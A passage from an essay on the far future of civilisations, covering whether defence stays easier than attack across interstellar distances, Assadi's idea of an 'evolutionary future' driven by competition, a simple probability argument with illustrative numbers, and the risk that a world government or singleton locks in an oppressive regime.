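Defence may not stay easier than attack. Assadi mentions the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, whose isolation protected them from farming societies until ships could reach them. In a 2022 essay that also appears in *Our Future*, Hanson suggests that moving military forces at more than about 2% of the speed of light might take a ruinous amount of resources. Reinforcements from 100 light years away would then take at least 5,000 years to arrive, and the side with more resources nearby would usually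 win. If fast transport took few resources, a united civilisation could tax its interior, gather a huge force at the border and overwhelm a less organised neighbour. Fearing this, civilisations could waste much of what they owned on armies that never fought.

### Whether anyone gets to choose

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The rise of farming is the historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farming societies took over most of the territory. According to Assadi, a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent such a future.

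If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are missing, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi gives no estimates, but with invented values of 70%, 60% and 50%, the minimum is 21%. Dismissing the possibility requires being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. The true probability could be well above the minimum, because a condition can hold and still not be enough. For example, a world government might never try to limit competition, or might not last. Assadi notes that one that broke up after a million years would have controlled only a small part of the future. If probes took two million years to cross the Galaxy, that government would break up halfway through the crossing.

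Trying to prevent an evolutionary future also carries risks. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that avoiding all change would help it stay in power. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime permanent. If such a regime launched the probes, they would carry its rules to every star they reached, and loyalty checks and onboard guards would stop later generations from changing those rules.
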